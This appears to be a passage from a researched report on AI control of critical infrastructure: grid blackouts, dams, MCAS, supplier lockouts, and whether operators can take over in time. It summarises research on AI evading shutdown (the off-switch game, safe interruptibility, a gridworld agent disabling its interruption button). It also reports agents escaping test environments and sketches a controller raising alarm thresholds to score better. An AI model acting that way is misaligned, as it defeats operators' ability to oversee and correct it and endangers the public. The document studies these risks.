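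The Norwegian police security service has linked the attack to a pro-Russian group. *Need for continuous increased vigilance and heightened preparedness*, a notice from Norway's petroleum regulator, Havtil, mentions a second, similar attack on a Norwegian industrial system. The police consider the two connected but have not published the details.

People did the planning in all these cases. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes a campaign in 2025 and 2026 in which intruders used commercial language models. One target was the water and drainage utility of the Monterrey region in Mexico. After the intruders got into its office computers, Anthropic's Claude identified a system connected to the utility's OT as a possible critical target, without being told to look for one. The attempt to get from there into the OT failed, and Dragos, the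 security company that analysed the campaign, found no sign that the intruders had reached the pumps and valves.

Dragos sells protection for industrial systems, so it has an interest in the warning, but its finding is fairly modest. The models mainly sped up known methods and added no new way of attacking industrial equipment. The speed still matters to a utility because it leaves staff less time to notice a break-in on the office network before the intruder tries to attack the plant.

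### Designs that overrule the operator

Equipment that nobody has attacked can override its operators too. Designers often intend this, often with good reason. For example, a gate controller that rejects a set point of 1,005 metres protects the valley from a typing error. At the Maeslant barrier, staff can run the motors locally only if another controller permits it. These overrides cause problems when they are based on false information.

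The Boeing 737 MAX airliner had such a function, called MCAS. It followed written rules and involved no machine learning. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing had fitted two sensors for this angle, but MCAS read only one at a time.

On 29 October 2018, the angle-of-attack sensor in use on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high, which led MCAS, an automatic control system, to push the nose down. According to the 2019 final report by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the captain interrupted MCAS and brought the nose back up by pressing a switch on his control column. Five seconds after he let go, MCAS started again because the sensor still gave the same reading. He countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed.

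On older 737s, pilots could stop the stabiliser from pushing the nose down by pulling back on the control column. Boeing removed that protection for MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic nose-down system, because pilots might well be pulling back when MCAS was needed. Two switches could still cut off the stabiliser's motor. The evening before Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in 2018, a different crew used them on the same aircraft after the same fault and landed safely. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so neither crew knew what was pushing the nose down.

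By March 2019 Boeing had told pilots to use the cut-out switches, and the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did so. The switches stopped MCAS, but they also cut off the motor that the pilots needed to reverse what MCAS had done. The pilots could then adjust the tail only with a hand wheel, and at the speed they were flying the forces on the tail were too great for them to turn it. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

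An override can therefore work as designed and still be useless. The hypothetical reservoir would have the same defect if operators could stop its controller only by cutting power to the gate motor. This would stop a faulty command, but the operator would then have to wind a heavy gate by hand against the water.

Other automatic functions act too fast for people to intervene. On 28 September 2016, storms damaged power lines in South Australia and caused six voltage dips within about two minutes. Many of the state's wind turbines were set to cut their output after a certain number of dips. According to the Australian Energy Market Operator's final report on the blackout (2017), they cut it by 456 megawatts in less than seven seconds. The line from the neighbouring state was then overloaded and disconnected, and the whole of South Australia lost power.

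No one could have typed a command in that time. The operator could only have prepared by importing less power before the storm, which required knowing about the setting in the turbines' software. The operator did not know about the setting, which was missing from the models it used to plan for such faults.

### Suppliers

A utility may own its equipment and still need someone else's permission to run it. In 2022 several trains of a Polish regional railway wouldn't start after an independent workshop had serviced them. The workshop hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, who found that the trains' software disabled a train under certain conditions, for example after it had stood for some time at the coordinates of a competitor's workshop. They presented their findings at a conference in Hamburg in December 2023. The manufacturer, Newag, denies having put those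 conditions in the software and has sued the researchers.

Solar inverters, which convert a panel's output for household use, have been disabled in a similar way. In November 2024 some owners of inverters made by the Chinese company Deye found them switched off, with a message that the model was not for use in the United States. Another company, Sol-Ark, held the right to sell Deye's products there, and customers lost the use of their inverters because of a dispute over sales territories.

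More often, the supplier fails without meaning to. On 24 February 2022 an attack on the satellite company Viasat disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe. The German manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts. The turbines kept running in automatic mode, as the Polish wind farms did later, and technicians spent weeks restoring contact. Enercon was not the target and had no control over the satellite network.

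Users can also lose control of a product because it has no backup controls. Eight Sleep's heated and cooled mattress was controlled through the cloud. When part of Amazon's cloud failed on 20 October 2025, owners complained that their beds were stuck at the wrong temperature. The company then added a way to control the bed directly from a nearby phone.

A supplier of AI models can withdraw the model itself. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, its programming model, but kept it available to researchers after protests. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models. Windsurf, which makes programming software, said it had less than a week's warning and had to find capacity elsewhere. These customers had alternatives and could tolerate a week of disruption.

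If a supplier's model sets a reservoir's target level and then goes offline, the effect depends on what the gate's local controller does without new instructions. Suppose the usual target is 100 metres and the local controller keeps the last valid one it received. If the model had lowered the target to 99.5 metres to make room for a storm, the reservoir would stay half a metre too low. Over two square kilometres, that is a million cubic metres of water that farmers or households might need in summer. If the last target was 100.5 metres and a storm is coming, the dam would begin the storm with half its usual one-metre margin. Operators can correct either target in a minute if they still have the right to enter a set point and someone remembers how to choose one.

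Suppliers can also change a model without withdrawing it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, put the same questions to two versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released three months apart. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent. Critics objected that the newer version differed more in how it tended to answer than in what it could do. A controller needs new tests after either kind of change. Operators can still override a changed controller, but they no longer know what they might have to override, and may not notice for some time.

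### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple decision theory model to examine whether a machine could have a reason of its own to prevent people from stopping it. In the model, the machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Its goal is to achieve whatever the person values, but it is uncertain whether the action would do so.

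Suppose the controller at the reservoir is considering a large release ahead of a storm. If the storm comes, the release is worth +10, in whatever units the operators use. If it doesn't, they have wasted water and flooded a footpath for nothing, which is worth −20. The controller gives the storm a probability of 0.8. Switching itself off is worth 0, and acting at once is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

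An operator who always knew better would allow the release when it was right and stop it when it was wrong. Deferring to such a person would be worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Real operators make mistakes. If they give the wrong answer at a rate e, in both kinds of case, they allow the good release with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e

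This is more than 4 as long as the operator's error rate, e, is below one third. Even an operator who is wrong one time in four raises the expected value from 4 to 5. A machine that calculated this would leave its off switch alone, because the switch makes the machine's goal easier to reach.

The incentive comes entirely from the machine's uncertainty, and shrinks as the uncertainty does. With the same payoffs but other probabilities, the operator has to be much better:

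| Probability that the action is right | Value of acting at once | Deferring is better if the operator errs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 33% of the time |
| 90% | 7 | 18% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 2% |
| 99.999% | 9.9997 | 0.002% |

The last row is close to the argument for the Maeslant barrier. CGI's rate for human error is 50 times higher than that row allows, so in the game, too, the best choice is for the machine not to wait for a person. If the figures are right, that choice is correct, and both a well-designed machine and a well-informed public authority would make it.

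A controller that is confident and wrong can give up human correction when it would help most. Suppose its forecasts have drifted, so that it puts the chance of a storm at 99 per cent when the true figure is still 80 per cent, and the operator errs one time in ten. The controller calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and deferring 8.9, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth 4 and deferring 6.8. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) makes this objection with examples in which a programmer's error in the machine's model of human values removes its reason to obey a shutdown command.

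Another objection is that loss of view also takes away a machine's reason to defer. An operator who can't tell a good release from a bad one can only approve everything, which is worth 4, or block everything, which is worth 0. Deferring then gains nothing over acting, and any delay makes deferring worse. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show that when the machine knows things the person doesn't, the best strategy can include avoiding shutdown even if the person is perfectly rational.

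The off-switch game also assumes that the machine already has the operators' interests as its goal and treats their veto as information about those interests, which is the hardest part to achieve. An ordinary reinforcement learner is trained on a reward that engineers wrote down, such as one for keeping the level close to target. It treats that reward as certain, so it doesn't use an operator's refusal as evidence of what the reward should have been. The game is therefore best read as a proposal for how to build machines, and it predicts little about existing controllers.

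### Training on data that contain overrides

A plain reinforcement learner can still learn from being overridden, and it may learn the wrong thing. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defines a learner as safely interruptible if it ends up with the behaviour that would be best if no one ever interrupted it. Whether a learner meets this definition depends on a detail of its learning rule.

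In a hypothetical example, a learned planner decides each evening whether to keep a reservoir high or low overnight. If it keeps the level low, it earns 8 points and operators leave it alone. If it keeps the level high, its best release the next morning earns 10 points, but on half of those mornings operators step in and release water early, which earns 4.

Sarsa, a standard learning rule, values a situation by the action that actually follows, whoever chose it. It values the high level at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, which is less than 8, so the planner learns to keep the water low and the operators no longer have a reason to intervene. Q-learning, another standard rule, values a situation by the best action available, whether or not anyone takes it. It values the high level at 10, so the planner keeps choosing that level and the operators keep overriding the planner. Orseau and Armstrong prove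 that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa is not, although a small change to Sarsa fixes this.

Keeping the water low does no harm in this example, but the same arithmetic applies to anything correlated with overrides. If the day shift tends to cut back large releases and the night shift lets them through, a planner that learns as Sarsa does will move its large releases to the night. It can do this without any representation of the operators, because the time of day is one of its inputs and large releases score better at night.

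*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small version of this. A program had to cross a grid to a goal, and on the way it passed a square where, half the time, an interruption held it in place for the rest of the episode. A button elsewhere on the grid turned the interruptions off. A learner of the same general kind as Sarsa learned to detour to press the button, because this raised its average score.

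Old records can also make a dangerous command look safe if they leave out operators' corrections. Suppose the previous controller ordered a release of 240 cubic metres a second in 100 storms, operators cut it back in 95 of them, and the valley flooded in four of the remaining five. If the log holds only the controller's orders, a new controller learns that such an order leads to a flood 4 per cent of the time, even though the figure is 80 per cent when the order is carried out. To avoid this error, engineers need to record what the gate actually did and who ordered it.

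The main objection to safe interruptibility is that an override is often right. If operators release water early because a high reservoir soaks the foundations of nearby houses, and the reward doesn't account for the houses, their interventions are the only evidence of the problem in the data, and Q-learning is designed to ignore them. The off-switch game assumes instead that a person's decision is evidence about what is valuable. Neither assumption holds for every override. Someone has to record which overrides were tests, because pressing the button for the monthly test gives the controller no information about water, while pressing it in a storm may give it a lot.

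The proof also requires conditions that a dam controller can't meet. The learner must keep trying every action in every situation indefinitely, and in the simplest case it stores a separate value for each combination. Thirty years of weather data includes only a handful of great floods, and a neural network trained on that data has tried almost no actions during them. Even a learner that meets the conditions is only indifferent to interruptions, so it has no reason either to disable the override or to keep it working.

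### Narrow controllers and general agents

Both models are easy to misapply because they don't specify what the machine can do. The learned controller in Yokogawa's distillation plant could only adjust certain valves. It had no command that affected the operators' switch and no data about the operators, so it could not have kept them from taking over, even if doing so would have improved its score. Such a controller can still shift its actions to times or conditions in which people intervene less. Engineers can check for this by comparing its recorded actions when operators override it often with those when they override it less often.

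A general agent built on a language model may be able to write programs, log in to other computers and send messages, so it may be able to avoid interruption in ways nobody listed among its possible actions. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, which sells security to industrial operators, writes in the trade magazine POWER that agents from two leading developers recently escaped their test environments and broke into several companies as a side effect of pursuing another goal. Those agents were working on computer tasks, so engineers can learn little from their behaviour about a program that can only set a valve.

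An AI system can gain control gradually without anyone deciding that it should. For example, a reservoir's planning model may at first only propose a target water level. Staff grow tired of copying its targets by hand, so they let it write them directly. It then sets off too many alarms, so someone lets it adjust the alarm thresholds. If its reward function penalizes every alarm, raising the thresholds becomes the easiest way to improve its score, and operators will stop seeing alarms.

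## What would failure or lockout mean for public safety?

The harm from losing a controller depends largely on how long the process can run safely without it, and a lockout becomes dangerous when it lasts longer than that. A power grid can collapse before anyone has read the first alarm, while a programme of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) could stop for months with little effect on the temperature.

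The table below compares five processes. Its figures for power grids come from official investigations of two outages, neither of which was caused by AI control. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) presents the findings of an expert panel set up by Europe's grid operators. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), by the US energy regulator (FERC) and the body responsible for grid reliability in North America (NERC), covers the Texas power crisis.

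| Process | Time without a working controller | Harm | People exposed | Fallback | Basis for the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | 24 seconds in Spain; up to nine minutes in Texas | Blackout, with loss of heating, medical equipment and water pumps | Up to tens of millions | Automatic load cuts; restarting the grid from power stations that need no outside supply | ENTSO-E; FERC and NERC |
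| Drinking water | Hours, until the tanks run low | Low pressure, contaminated water | A town or a city | Pumps and chemical dosing run by hand; notices to boil water | Worked example below |
| Storm surge barrier | The hours before the peak, less the 80 minutes the Maeslant doors took to close in 2023 and the time to fill the docks | Flooding from the sea, or from the river behind a closed barrier | Low-lying areas around Rotterdam and Dordrecht | A crew on site; dikes | Zijderveld and colleagues |
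| Reservoir in flood | Under 3 hours to 28 hours | Water over the top of the dam, which may break it | The valley below | A spillway; a gate that people can move by hand | The hypothetical reservoir |
| SAI | Months | Rapid warming | Everyone | Spare aircraft and particles | Waxman and colleagues; worked example below |

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power in Europe's first blackout caused by excessive voltage. Operators control voltage partly through reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby.

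That morning the flow of power had begun to oscillate. The Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations, but their measures left some lines carrying less power, which raises their voltage. The voltage had at times been low during the oscillations, so staff had disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that lower voltage by absorbing reactive power. Staff switch these reactors by hand. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and they had no time to connect the rest. Many wind and solar plants couldn't respond to the rising voltage, because they absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output.

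Generators then began to disconnect. Spain lost 355 megawatts in Granada at 12:32:57, 727 in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 across five provinces a second later. These first three losses came to about 2,000 megawatts, or 8 per cent of the Spanish load of 25,638 megawatts reported by the trade publication Digital Substation. Each loss also removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. According to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*, the panel's co-leader Klaus Kaschnitz put the point of no return at 12:33:18. Three seconds later, Spain's alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

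Automatic load shedding activated in both countries but couldn't stop the collapse. It disconnects customers when generation is too low, but here the voltage was too high, and disconnecting customers tends to raise it.

The blackout is weak evidence against automation because its causes included slow manual switching and generators that did not respond to voltage. In October 2025, the chair of ENTSO-E's board said nothing in the findings indicated a cyberattack, according to The Sun (Malaysia).

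Officials attributed seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal to the blackout. Four of the eight resulted from carbon monoxide or fire, common dangers when people improvise heat, light or power at home. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, looked for less direct effects by comparing all deaths with the number expected without a blackout. They estimate 167 extra deaths in Spain over three days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300, and found no clear increase in Portugal. Over the whole week, the Spanish estimate fell to 72, with a range that included zero. The blackout may have brought forward the deaths of very frail people by a few days.

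Spain's national mortality monitoring system produced a similar but less certain estimate. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, report 147 extra deaths over three days, with a range from 35 fewer than expected to 330 more. Eleven of the 162 comparison days had a larger three-day excess, so chance could explain the figure. The outage also interrupted death reports to the system for several days.

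### The Texas power crisis

In February 2021 cold weather brought the Texas grid within minutes of a similar collapse, which its operators prevented by cutting off customers. Across Texas and neighbouring states, 1,045 generating units failed, lost output or couldn't start, many of them repeatedly. Frozen equipment caused 44 per cent of these failures, and fuel problems, mostly a shortage of natural gas, caused 31 per cent. Most of the units that froze did so at temperatures they were supposed to withstand.

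When demand exceeds generation, a grid's frequency falls below its normal 60 hertz. At 1:51 a.m. on 15 February, the Texas grid's frequency fell below 59.4 hertz, which started a nine-minute timer in the protective relays at many power stations. If it had stayed there until the timer ran out, another 17,000 megawatts of generation would have disconnected, possibly blacking out the entire grid. Staff at ERCOT, the grid operator, had already ordered local companies to disconnect 2,000 megawatts of demand. Between 1:50 and 2:00 they ordered another 8,500 megawatts disconnected. The frequency rose above 59.4 hertz after 4 minutes and 23 seconds.

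If someone had locked ERCOT's staff out at 1:50, they couldn't have given those last orders. The next defence was a set of relays that automatically disconnect 5 per cent of demand when the frequency falls to 59.3 hertz. The frequency fell as low as 59.304. FERC and NERC warn that automatic cuts on top of the earlier ones might have pushed the frequency or local voltages too high and disconnected more power stations. They say only a detailed simulation could show how far the blackout would have spread.

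The cuts later reached 20,000 megawatts. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, in freezing weather. Some of the cuts worsened the shortage by shutting off power to facilities that supplied gas to power stations. The city of Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations.

The state health department's final count was 246 deaths related to the storm, up from a count of 210 in July 2021. Insurance Journal (2022) lists the causes: 161 people died of exposure to cold, 25 of an existing illness that got worse, for example after an interruption to dialysis or oxygen treatment, 22 on dangerous roads, 19 from carbon monoxide, 10 from fires and 9 from falls and other injuries. Of those who died of exposure, 125 were at least 60 years old. The power cuts did not cause all of the deaths, but FERC and NERC, using the earlier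 count, connect most of them to the cuts.

Winter Storm Uri may have killed more people than the official count shows. The Texas health department counted a death only when a medical certifier had verified its link to the storm (Texas DSHS, 2021). BuzzFeed estimated that the real toll was four or five times the official one, then 151, as reported by The Texas Tribune (2022). Nursing homes were especially vulnerable. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* found that 231 of 1,174 Texas nursing homes reported losing power or water, and that mortality was higher in those homes.

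The Iberian blackout affected more than ten times as many people as the Texas outage, but it lasted about ten hours in mild weather. Even if the estimate of 167 extra deaths is right, it killed about three people per million affected, compared with roughly 55 storm deaths per million Texans without power. The comparison is rough because the two figures count different things, but it suggests that the length of an outage and the weather can matter more than the number of people affected.

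### Water systems and reservoirs

In Texas, power cuts and burst pipes reduced the water pressure, and authorities told more than 14 million people to boil their water. High pressure pushes clean water out through leaks in the pipes, but when the pressure falls, dirty water from the soil can get in.

If the pumps stop, stored water gives a water company some time to respond. A town of 20,000 people who each use 150 litres a day needs 125 cubic metres an hour, so a full tank of 1,000 cubic metres lasts eight hours. A failure in treatment can do harm sooner and is harder to notice, because contaminated water flows normally and may look clean. In Walkerton, Ontario, in May 2000, bacteria from cattle manure entered a town well that had too little chlorine. Seven people died and about 2,300 fell ill. The public inquiry concluded that continuous monitors for chlorine and cloudiness would have prevented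 the outbreak.

The time operators have to intervene at a reservoir depends on how much room remains behind the dam, and a controller can fill that space without anyone noticing. On 14 December 2005, automatic pumps overfilled the Taum Sauk reservoir on a hilltop in Missouri. Its water level sensors had come loose and read too low, and the backup sensors were too high to stop the pumps in time. The wall broke, and the reservoir emptied in less than half an hour. The flood swept away the house of a park superintendent, whose family of five survived. The campground below was nearly empty because it was winter. The pumps followed written rules, but the same readings would have given a learned controller no better basis for stopping them.

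### Termination shock

Aerosol injection would hide warming without removing the greenhouse gases that cause it. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, but the particles fall out within a year or two, so the hidden warming would appear quickly if injections stopped, an effect called termination shock.

The one-box climate model used earlier to explain SAI controllers shows how quickly. As before, the planet loses an extra 1.2 W/m² to space for each degree of warming, and its heat capacity here is 8 watt-years per square metre for each degree. If the particles were masking 2 W/m² of greenhouse forcing and all of it returned at once, then

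8 × rate of warming = 2 − 1.2 × extra warming

The warming stops when the right-hand side reaches zero, at 2 / 1.2 = 1.7 °C. The time constant is 8 / 1.2 = 6.7 years, so about 63 per cent of the warming, or 1.05 °C, occurs in that time.

The particles would take some time to fall out, and a government could phase out the injections gradually. The next table gives the extra warming in degrees Celsius for several ways of losing the same 2 W/m².

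| How the masking ends | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.23 | 0.88 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Injections stop and 63% of the particles fall out in a year | 0.09 | 0.74 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Steady phase-out over 5 years | 0.02 | 0.49 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Steady phase-out over 10 years | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Steady phase-out over 50 years | Under 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.46 |

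Human activity warmed the planet by about 0.27 °C a decade between 2015 and 2024, according to Forster and colleagues' 2025 update of global climate indicators. A sudden stop to injections would add more than four times that much in the first decade, on top of any warming from greenhouse gases. Phasing them out over five years would hardly help. *Atmospheric Methane Removal as a Third Climate Intervention* (2026) uses a five-year phase-out in its scenarios and describes it as a rapid cessation. Even over ten years, the slowest shutdown in Stardust's requirements, the extra warming would be three times the present rate. To keep the extra warming near the present rate, operators would have to continue injecting for half a century or more.

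Full climate models include the deep ocean, which absorbs heat slowly. If it takes up about 0.7 W/m² for each degree of surface warming, the surface warms by about 1 °C in the first decade instead of 1.3 °C, and the rest of the warming follows over centuries. The one-box model therefore somewhat overstates the early warming, but not the danger of a sudden stop. In 2013, Jones and colleagues compared 11 climate models in which a simulated reduction in sunlight ended after 50 years, and all of them warmed rapidly. In 2007, Matthews and Caldeira had found with a simpler model that warming could reach 20 times the present rate, although their simulated programme was masking much more forcing when it failed.

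*Tradeoffs inherent in solar geoengineering peak-shaving strategies* (2021) notes that the more forcing a programme offsets, the more dangerous it is to stop suddenly. In the one-box model, the warming after a sudden stop is proportional to the amount masked, but the damage may grow faster. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), an economic model of termination risk, assumes that at low levels of masked warming, doubling the amount more than doubles the damage. Under that assumption, ending a programme early, while it masks little warming, would do little harm.

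### Would a lockout cause termination shock?

A short interruption would do little harm. In the model, nearly 40 per cent of the particles would be gone six months after injections stopped, but the planet would have warmed by less than 0.03 °C. If operators restored the particle layer soon afterwards, they would avoid nearly all of the shock.

Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, use this kind of recovery to argue that the danger is much smaller than many people assume. Governments would have a strong reason to resume injections, and if several could keep the programme going, none could end it alone. They expect the system to survive all but the most extreme catastrophes if there is spare equipment and an agreement among a few powerful countries. Parker (2018) added in an online discussion that a programme would still be vulnerable unless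 people chose to make it robust.

*The Geoengineering Put* instead assumes that injections never resume after a stop, and that a stop has the same chance of happening every year. If that chance were 1 per cent, the programme would have about a 40 per cent chance of stopping permanently within 50 years. The risk depends heavily on whether stops are temporary or permanent, and the paper assumes they are permanent to keep the mathematics simple.

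If a lockout disables the software that plans the injections, spare aircraft that depend on the same software can't replace the main fleet. But the controllers in the main SAI simulations change their commands only once a year, so crews could fly last year's schedule by hand for months. Greenhouse forcing would rise by less than 0.1 W/m² in a year, so the error would be small. Crews would need a copy of the schedule outside the locked system and aircraft that can fly without it. Parker and Irvine's argument holds up well in this case.

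A second fleet offers less protection against the loss of a supplier. If one company makes the particles, the second fleet will have nothing to spread once the stock runs out. Many chemical companies could produce sulphur dioxide, but a purpose-made particle might have only one manufacturer. A six-month stock might run out before a legal dispute is settled or a new factory is built.

Spare capacity also doesn't help if the locked system keeps injecting particles when it should stop. Ground crews could refuse to load the aircraft, but only if they agreed that injections should end. The spare capacity that protects the programme against a sudden stop would also let other countries carry on if one country wanted to end it for a good reason, such as a failed monsoon that its government blamed on the particles.

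### When a controller does the wrong thing

Controllers can also endanger people by acting when they shouldn't. If the Maeslant barrier closed without a storm, it would block ships to and from Rotterdam and hold back the Rhine. If the river was high and operators couldn't reopen the barrier, the water could flood the land the barrier was built to protect. Closing the barrier when in doubt is therefore not a safe rule for a fallback controller.

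In Texas, relays set to act at 59.3 hertz disconnected about 276 megawatts of demand, perhaps prematurely, since the lowest recorded frequency was slightly higher. A controller that wrongly disconnected 20,000 megawatts would leave people as cold as a real shortage would, and the sudden loss of demand could push the frequency too high and trip more power stations. Operators who still had control could probably reconnect most customers within hours, because the power stations would have fuel, but if they were locked out, the outage could last for days.

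A missed flood warning harms people even when no equipment has moved, so monitoring pumps and gates won't detect it. Regional authorities in the province of Valencia sent an alert to mobile phones at 20:11 on 29 October 2024, when many streets were already under water. More than 220 people died in the province. People decided when to send that alert, but an automatic warning system could cause the same delay if its forecast underestimated the rain, as a learned weather model might if its training data included no such storm.

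### Failures at many sites at once

Engineers often protect against failure by duplicating equipment. Suppose a dam has two gates, and each fails to open 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both gates fail 1 time in 10,000. If a tenth of each gate's failures come from a fault in software the gates share, both fail about 1 time in 1,000. A third gate with the same software would hardly lower that rate, because the shared fault would stop all three.

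The same applies to separate towns that share a model or supplier. Their controllers can make the same error in an unusual storm, drift in the same way or receive the same bad update. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many computers one by one. An attacker can also exploit what sites have in common, as when intruders cut the links to at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms on one day.

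Simultaneous failures at many sites also use up the staff and supplies that could cover a single failure. If one waterworks fails, a technician can probably reach it before an eight-hour tank runs dry. If 200 fail together and a region has ten technicians who can each repair four a day, the last town waits five days. Its neighbours can't send water or staff because they have the same problem.

Controllers can also disturb each other even when each one works correctly. If software in a million homes switches on a two-kilowatt appliance at the cheapest hour, and that hour is the same for every home, demand jumps by 2,000 megawatts. That equals the generation Spain lost in the first three disconnections of its blackout.

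Using different controllers doesn't automatically solve this. RAND, a US research organisation, describes thousands of simulations of a power grid in which some operators had AI and others did not. The grid performed well until a critical mass of operators used AI. Those without it then struggled to interpret and respond to the others' unexpected decisions. These simulations, described in a working paper, identify a possible problem but don't show how likely it is on a real grid. RAND also found benefits in a model of one very cold week in Europe, where software that adjusted heating and cooling in large buildings more than doubled the grid's reserves and cut average costs by about 10 per cent.

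### A forecast of a national shutdown

The consultancy Gartner expects a much larger failure by 2028. Its announcement, *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026), suggests that the cause may be a well-meaning engineer, a faulty update script or a misplaced decimal point. The announcement gives no method or probability, and refers clients to a fuller report. It also doesn't define how much infrastructure must shut down, or for how long, for the forecast to count as correct.

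The forecast is thus the opinion of Gartner, a consultancy that sells advice on the risks it describes. The misconfiguration it warns about is plausible, since similar errors have caused failures in ordinary software for decades. Its main example is a model that mistakes normal electricity demand for instability and cuts off whole regions. That could happen only if a grid company let the model's output disconnect customers without an independent check. Grid operators now use learned models mainly for forecasts, so they could still avoid this risk.

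## Can a human supervisor take over in time?

An operator who sees a controller going wrong can prevent harm only if four steps together take less time than the process allows:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time allowed

The clock starts when the fault occurs, which may be long before an alarm sounds, and it stops only when the equipment has responded.

### Twenty-one seconds and three and a half hours

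In the Iberian blackout of April 2025, 21 seconds passed between the first large loss of generation and the point of no return, too little time for any control room to respond. At TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany, operators direct some switching by telephone, and a single call could take 21 seconds. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) sketches a scenario in which a TenneT operator and an AI system respond to the sudden failure of a piece of the grid. The operator gives the software up to five minutes to find a remedy, about 14 times as long as the 21 seconds in the Iberian blackout. The scenario is a design exercise and nobody timed it, but it shows what grid engineers regard as a fast response.

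By 12:33 only automatic equipment could have saved the Spanish grid. People had a chance to prevent the blackout earlier in the day by connecting more of the reactors that lower the voltage. In Texas in 2021, staff needed less than half of the nine minutes they had. They were already cutting demand when the nine minutes began, so they had little left to notice or understand.

The open gates at IJmuiden in November 2023 gave people much longer, and they used most of it up before anyone acted.

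| Step | What happened | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The gates stay open at 3:52, and the water board's staff see the canal rising at 5:00 | 68 |
| Understand and decide | They work out that the gates must be open, and contact Rijkswaterstaat at 6:06 | 66 |
| Act | A technician closes the gates on site at 7:24 | 78 |

The total is 212 minutes. At the hypothetical reservoir, the same response would leave a day to spare in dry weather, but it would come 45 minutes too late in the storm that fills the dam in 167 minutes. A working alarm that identified the gates could have cut the first two steps to a few minutes. The other steps take 78 minutes, so the response would then finish before the dam filled, even in the storm.

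Utilities can time the steps of a takeover from records they already keep. In *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. When a pressure controller failed, the software logged how long each person took to switch a valve to manual, finish adjusting it and clear the alarm. In the hardest scenario, many alarms went off and participants had to keep the reactor running without overheating for 18 minutes, by which time a colleague in the plant was supposed to have repaired the cooling.

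In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) suggested matching the response to the speed of the failure. If there are several minutes to work out what is happening, the operator can shut the process down. With faster failures, well-practised manual responses may give the operator more time. She concluded that a failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the process if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

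### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge's main argument was that automation makes the operator's remaining work harder. Designers often automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave them the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which are mostly rare and difficult. The machine now does the routine work that used to keep operators in practice.

Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Suppose the hypothetical reservoir is 20 centimetres too high, with 60 cubic metres a second flowing in. A skilled operator raises the release to 115 cubic metres a second for two hours, then returns it to 60. A rusty one opens the gate too far, watches the level drop past the target, closes the gate too far, and sends a series of surges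 down the river. The rusty operator can't easily tell whether faulty equipment or their own handling of the gate is causing the swings.

Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge observed that people who controlled plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the process. Someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic controller has had no such preparation, and must either act on very little information or try to gather more when there may not be enough time.

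Having an operator watch the controller all day doesn't ensure that they can take over in time. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened. An alarm therefore has to monitor the controller, and someone has to notice when the alarm fails, as nobody did in Ohio in 2003. If engineers installed the computer because it can process more factors faster than a person, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether they look acceptable.

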